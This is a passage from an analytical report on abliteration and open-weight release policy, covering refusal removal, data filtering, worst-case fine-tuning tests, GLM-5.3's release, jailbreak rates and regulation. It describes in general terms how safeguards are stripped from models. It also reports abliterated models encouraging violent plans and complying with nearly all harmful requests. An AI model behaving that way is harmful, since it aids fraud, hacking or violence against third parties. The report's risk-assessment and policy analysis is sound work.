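Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tested whether refusals learned this early survive the loss of the refusal direction. They removed that direction from six versions of the model while each was running, and compared the answers to 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests. The version trained only on safe and rewritten text refused the most harmful requests before the edit but lost many of those refusals after it. Versions trained with the markers or the refusal dialogues lost fewer. The version that combined all the methods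 changed the least and still refused most harmful requests.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that a mixture of signals spreads safety over more of the model's internal representation, so a single deletion cannot remove it. The evidence is limited. They tested one abliteration recipe on small models, and it had no effect on Qwen3, although others have published abliterated versions of it. A search over layers and strengths, or a method like arbitrary-rank ablation, might have removed the remaining refusals.

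### What developers report

Some developers of open models filter their pretraining data. Maiwald and colleagues cite the reports on Llama 3 and Gemma 3 as examples, along with two biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, whose developers left out many viral sequences. But O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what leading language-model developers had disclosed by 2025 and found that none had said precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result.

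Without those details, readers can't tell from the word "filtering" whether dangerous knowledge was removed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing sexual content and personal data, and leaves filters for individual harms to future training. Removing sexual content and personal data may be worthwhile, but it would not keep a model from learning about weapons.

### Where filtering falls short

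Much dangerous knowledge is also useful. One category of the WMDP biology test covers research on viral vectors, which doctors use to deliver gene therapies. Filtering out this subject makes the model less useful to biologists as well as terrorists, and once the weights are public, nobody can restore the knowledge for biologists alone. For hosted models, Rathi and Radford suggest offering a filtered version to everyone and a complete one to trusted users. An open release has no equivalent, because giving trusted users the complete weights would create some risk of a leak.

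Some dangerous abilities do not depend on a separate body of facts. Finding a security flaw requires knowing how a program works and spotting where it goes wrong, and a model learns both skills from ordinary code. Deleting hacking manuals might remove some specialised techniques, but removing the ability itself would probably mean deleting much of the data that makes the model good at programming. The main filtering experiments all concern biology or medicine, so they provide little evidence for or against this.

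Even for factual subjects, developers can only guess which texts matter. Rathi and Radford note that their classifier finds text about medicine, which is not quite the same as text that makes a model better at medicine. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences but notes that researchers have not yet established which training content leads to which capabilities. A very capable model might also learn a subject from the few documents that a filter misses.

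### Deleting refusals and deleting knowledge

Hartford's refusal filtering and the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* both work by searching a dataset for certain phrases and deleting the matches. They have opposite effects because the deleted text would have taught different things. Deleting refusals removes only a superficial behaviour, so Hartford's model kept what LLaMA had learned in pretraining.

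After removing the refusals from a model trained on filtered data, an attacker still has to find the missing texts, check that they are sound, and either train the model on them or supply them with each request. Dombrowski and colleagues use a formula that multiplies compliance by accuracy. Removing refusals raises compliance, while filtering lowers accuracy. An abliterated copy of a well-filtered model should therefore comply with nearly every request but be of little use on the filtered subject, although none of these studies tested one. On every other subject, such as fraud or harassment, it would be as helpful as any other edited model.

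## What follows for releasing open weights

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and gave access only to selected security partners during that time. It then published the weights. A few days later, on 31 August, a California startup launched a version with most of the refusals removed.

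A developer who publishes a capable model should expect people to release copies with the refusals removed almost immediately. Publishing the model in effect publishes those copies too, so the developer has to judge what people could do with either version.

### How far edited models have spread

Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and more than 6,000 in May 2026, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July it hosted more than 6,500 models with labels showing that someone had removed their safeguards. The July count also includes models edited in other ways, so the difference between the May and July figures does not measure growth.

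Counting labels gives only a rough total because it misses edited models with ordinary names and counts the same edit several times if people upload it in several compressed formats. Lin and colleagues instead traced which models and datasets were derived from which others, though their total of more than 11,000 includes some unedited models. None of these figures measures how many people use the models.

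Size used to limit who could run the most capable edited models. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so its weights take up 320 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter, and few people have a machine that can hold them. The startup removes this obstacle by hosting the edited model itself. A company that hosts an edited model can evidently still set limits on it. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, reports that the startup advertises the model for offensive hacking work that other models refuse, but that the model will not write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm.

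### Evidence of misuse

Thousands of edited models are easy to get, but that does not show how much harm they do. The best evidence of harmful intent is still the 411 malicious applications that 10a Labs found on GitHub, though their existence does not show that anyone was harmed.

NPR reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy a well-known building. It also describes a cybercrime forum where a user who wanted AI to make scam calls asked how to get around a model's safeguards, and another user recommended a weight-editing program. We don't know whether either person went any further, or whether the model's answers were any good.

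People also misuse unedited models. NPR notes that users of popular chatbots have planned mass violence with the safeguards in place. *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026) reports that over eight months Anthropic detected several attempts to use Claude, its closed model, for work on biological weapons or on software for conventional ones. These attempts show that some people want this kind of help, but Anthropic knows about them only because it can monitor Claude. Someone who put the same questions to an edited model at home would leave no record with any company, so the small number of documented cases is poor evidence that misuse is rare and no evidence that it is common.

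Some of the harm might not depend on dangerous information. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US counterterrorism research centre, told NPR that some abliterated models respond to violent plans with cheerful encouragement, which could push an isolated person further. Fafuła and Ko both found signs that edited models became more positive or agreeable, which would fit Hunter's account, although neither tested conversations about violence.

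### Testing the model an attacker could make

Developers of open-weight models have usually estimated the danger of a release by measuring how often the official version refuses. Work at OpenAI shows that this can be misleading. One of the company's tests asks for detailed written answers about five stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss-120b scored about 0% because it refused every question, while human experts scored about 20%. After further training, a version of the same model scored higher than the experts.

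This result comes from *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Before the model's release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous the most skilled attackers could make it. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and at least $1 million for computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They then took that attacker's role, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software.

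Wallace and colleagues first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero and left its score on a test of graduate-level science about the same. Abliteration or cheap fine-tuning would produce a similar model, so a less thorough tester might have stopped there. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology, with practice in using a web browser, and another at hacking, with 264 puzzles from security competitions.

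The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it had become more capable. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than a non-refusing version of o3, OpenAI's closed model, on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, but lower on the company's other biology tests. On four tests run with an outside organisation, SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

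The hacking version hardly improved. The original model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures were general ones, such as giving up too early or managing its time badly. In five simulated computer networks, every model failed every time unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three quarters of them. An attacker searching for flaws in a copy of software could tolerate that many failures, but one trying to break into a live system unnoticed probably could not.

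OpenAI used these results to answer two questions. The first was whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss-120b to the danger level OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The company's internal safety group concluded that an attacker could not. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Another open model already scored about as well on most tests, and OpenAI published the weights.

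Wallace and colleagues probably overstated how far gpt-oss was ahead of rival open models, because they did not give those models the same training. But they may have understated gpt-oss's worst case, because they had limited training data, gave the model only simple tools, and did not put back the texts on dangerous subjects that OpenAI had filtered out before pretraining. A real attacker would also have years to try, and could use methods invented after August 2025.

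Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported this kind of fine-tuning before release. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai published scores on two hacking benchmarks and had security partners test the model for two weeks. A month after the weights were released, Anthropic, a competitor, reported results for a version it had abliterated and run on three sets of harmful requests. The original model's refusal scores were about 90% on all three sets. According to Wright, the abliterated version scored 3%, 2% and 12%, and Anthropic saw no significant loss of ability. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of removing the model's safeguards at about $1,200.

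The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests open models, but often after their release. CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) 22 days after that model came out, and judged the model's safeguards and security "mixed". Such late tests can warn people who defend computer systems, but can't affect the decision to release the model.

A developer running such a test should consider more than one kind of attacker. A hobbyist with an editing program gets roughly the abilities the model already has, without the refusals. A well-funded group can also train the model on new data for months. Hobbyists matter most for common crimes such as fraud, where many people might use the model, and well-funded groups matter most for biological weapons, where a single group could do great damage. In both cases the developer should search for the most dangerous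 modified version of the model that still works, as Hossain and colleagues did in *TamperBench*.

### What a release adds

OpenAI's second question concerned marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what is already available:

$$\text{marginal risk} = R(\text{existing models and the new one}) - R(\text{existing models})$$

Here *R* is the expected harm from misuse. If criminals can already download an equally capable model and remove its refusals, releasing a new one adds almost nothing to *R*, however dangerous the new model looks by itself. Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison with existing models more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do little about an open model after releasing it.

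The answer depends on which existing models are included in the comparison, as tests of GLM-5.3 show. Anthropic compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had given only to selected users because of the model's hacking ability. In one test, the models had to build a complete attack on a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a difference small enough to be chance. In a second test, which required taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%. GLM-5.2, the previous open version, never succeeded.

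The useful baseline for judging an open-weight release is what an attacker can already obtain, including closed models whose safeguards can be bypassed with a clever prompt. GLM-5.3 added little to what existing models could do if Mythos Preview is counted, but criminals could not get Mythos Preview. Compared with GLM-5.2, which they could download, GLM-5.3 added an ability that had been missing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time and never worked on the safeguarded Claude models tested. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, so an outside group should repeat the comparison. Still, the finding suggests that jailbroken closed models were not an easy substitute for GLM-5.3.

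The harm a release adds also depends on how soon another developer would publish an equally capable model. If a published model would lead to two serious incidents a month, and another developer will publish an equally capable one in five months regardless, the first release adds about ten incidents, because the later ones would have occurred anyway. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimated that the best open model in June 2026 was 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. If open models keep catching up this quickly, any one release brings the danger forward by months rather than years.

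This argument has a flaw when every developer uses it. Two developers might each publish because they expect the other to, even if neither would have published alone. Small risks can also add up over a series of releases. If each of ten models makes attackers 4 points better on some test, every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but attackers end up 40 points better off. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well. Between June and September 2026, a developer who compared new models only with the latest rival would have used three different baselines. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. CAISI then found that Kimi K3, from another Chinese company, outperformed it at building attacks, and by September GLM-5.3 had taken the lead in hacking.

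The benefits of a release should also be measured against what existing open models already provide. If a good open model already exists, a slightly better one adds little for a hospital that wants to keep its records in-house. But some benefits, such as lower prices and less dependence on any one developer, grow with the number of developers.

### Publish, wait or withhold

OpenAI's approach was to release gpt-oss if the most dangerous version that testers could make stayed below a set level of danger. This gives the developer a reason to look for evidence of danger and gives outsiders something to check. But the developer chooses the tests and the threshold, and decides whether the model has passed. The approach also doesn't specify what to do with a model that fails. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach the "High" level, and say that releasing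 models safely would then probably require new methods, such as ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks. The defences tested so far do not stop a determined attacker from doing so.

Other developers hold a model back once it can do something dangerous, either permanently or until others have had time to prepare. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to trusted security teams, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Fixing a flaw before criminals find it protects people even if an equally capable model appears later. Z.ai did something similar on a much smaller scale, but two weeks is a short time to find flaws, write fixes and get everyone to install them.

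The main argument for delaying release is that a developer can still publish the weights later, but cannot get the copies back if a published model turns out to be dangerous. If the model turns out to be harmless, the delay has lost a few months of benefits. This argument is weaker if a rival is about to publish a similar model anyway, and it does not settle how long to wait.

Casper and colleagues describe several ways to give people partial access in the meantime. A developer could publish most of a model's layers and keep the rest on its own servers. The model would then have to contact the server for every token, which would slow it down, and users might be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Encryption could in principle let people hold the weights without being able to use them freely, but existing systems can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, and gpt-oss-120b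 has more than a thousand times as many. A developer could also make the model run only on particular secure hardware, but many smaller organisations could not afford it. Casper and colleagues treat all three as steps towards a full release, since none gives users an independent copy.

These are among 16 unsolved technical problems in their review. Several others directly affect the decision to release a model's weights. Nobody knows which attacks a tester has to try and which are redundant, and testing all of them would take too many resources. Nor has anyone directly compared how well two large models do complex real tasks when one has dangerous knowledge and the other lacks it but can search the web. The research therefore can't yet support a developer's promise that an open release of a very capable model is safe.

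Supporters of open release think restrictions do more harm than good. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued in an open letter in July 2026 that startups, universities and public institutions can build on open models without paying for the most expensive closed ones. According to Wright, Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face endorsed the letter, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not. Companies on both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the processors that open models run on and has since agreed to buy Hugging Face, while OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell closed models.

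The letter also claims that open models can have better safeguards because more people can examine them. This works for ordinary open-source software: someone reports a flaw, the developers fix it, and users install the new version because they want to be protected. Outside researchers have learned much about refusals from open models, and almost every abliteration experiment depended on these models. But someone who has removed a model's refusals has no reason to install a version with better ones. Openness can therefore improve protection against accidents much more than against misuse.

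The case for local control is stronger. Vonk, who runs models at home, points out that nobody can take a local model away, raise its price or quietly change it. This can matter in an emergency. When an attacker broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company defended itself with GLM-5.2 after a commercial model refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). The developer of a popular editing program told NPR that if only the powerful can have unrestricted models, their power will be entrenched for good.

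The arguments for releasing weights and for withholding them apply mostly to different models. Even after someone removes their refusals, most open models give criminals little that they can't already get, so the benefits of openness should usually justify release. The difficult cases are the few models that would give attackers a new and serious ability. Releasing these still has some benefits, but defenders can get many of them through controlled access, and the argument for at least delaying release is strong. A developer can tell which kind a model is only by testing a version with its refusals removed before release.

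### What hosts and licences can do

Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. As Stokel-Walker points out, a model without refusals was not necessarily designed for any of these. In early October 2026 the company took down an edited version of GLM-5.3 that was labelled in its name as being for offensive hacking. The same person's other edited models stayed up, including a version of GLM-5.3 without that label, which users could download after accepting some conditions. Other models openly advertised for offensive hacking also stayed up, and the company did not explain why it treated them differently.

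Uploaders can easily evade a rule about a model's purpose if the host judges purpose by the description, because they can write a different one. A rule against all edited models would be clearer, but it would also exclude those made for research, fiction or authorised security testing. Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about whether platforms should allow such models.

Hosts could identify many edited models without relying on names. Plain abliteration is a rank-one edit, so a host that has the original can subtract one file from the other and look for this pattern. With the small matrices used earlier to illustrate the edit, the subtraction gives

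$$W - W' = \begin{pmatrix} 3.12 & -0.12 \\ 4.16 & -0.16 \end{pmatrix}$$

and both columns are multiples of the refusal direction, (0.6, 0.8). Compressing the edited model would blur the pattern, and fine-tuning or a newer kind of edit would leave a different one. Casper and colleagues review more general methods, some of which can reconstruct a family tree of models from their weights alone. But an edit made for a hospital's security team looks the same as one made for a criminal, so the host would still have to decide what to allow.

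People can also move a banned model elsewhere. When Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people, users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Hugging Face later removed some tools for making sexual deepfakes after journalists reported them, but Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found many others still there. Takedowns can still hinder casual misuse. Alan Woodward, a security expert interviewed by Stokel-Walker, sees a difference between criminals removing safeguards themselves and a popular site offering the results to everyone.

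Licences are an even weaker safeguard. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the work, so the startup that sells an edited version is allowed to do so. Other developers, including Meta, have attached lists of forbidden uses to their licences. Such a list gives the developer grounds to sue a company it can locate or to ask a host to remove a copy, and it may keep cautious businesses from building on edited models. It will not stop fraudsters, who are already breaking more serious laws, and winning in court does not delete the copies on other people's computers.

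### The law in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to businesses that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. A developer who publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information on the model's architecture and use, is exempt from only the first two duties.

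The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Under Article 55, developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act does not mention abliteration, but a developer could hardly assess an open model's risks properly without considering what users can do to its weights.

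That threshold measures the amount of computation used in training, not how dangerous the model is. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours. If each processor performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible rate, the total would be about 3 × 10²⁴, less than a third of the threshold. The Act may therefore not presume that testing is necessary for gpt-oss-120b, even though OpenAI ran the most thorough worst-case test so far on it.

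The Act also does little about the people who remove refusals. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 generally treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Abliteration and fine-tuning to remove refusals use a tiny fraction of that. Laws against fraud and child sexual abuse material, among others, still apply to what people do with the modified model.

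In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 directed federal agencies to set up a voluntary review of new models before release. Wright reports that under the resulting framework, introduced in August, the government asks the largest developers to submit models for a safety check, but that the details are not public and all open-source models are exempt. A check before release matters most for open models. No other federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models. Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, called it alarming that US companies can sell access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation.

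The administration also considered banning the use of Chinese open models in the United States, according to press reports in July that prompted Huang's letter. A ban could keep American companies from offering services such as the edited GLM-5.3. It would not affect edited versions of American models such as gpt-oss, or stop people abroad from attacking American targets.

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They hold the company that runs such a service responsible for what its model generates. They do not cover a company that develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public, or someone in another country who downloads a Chinese model and edits it.

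All these rules can be enforced against developers, hosts and companies that sell access, which are few and easy to find, but not against someone running a copy on a private computer. A Lawfare commentary concludes that governments cannot keep dangerous models from criminals and should focus on securing their own and private companies' computer systems. That goes too far if it means giving up on delaying access, because defenders need the time. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in spring 2026, and by the end of August anyone could download a model that built attacks almost as often. Defenders had less than five months to find and fix the flaws such a model could exploit.
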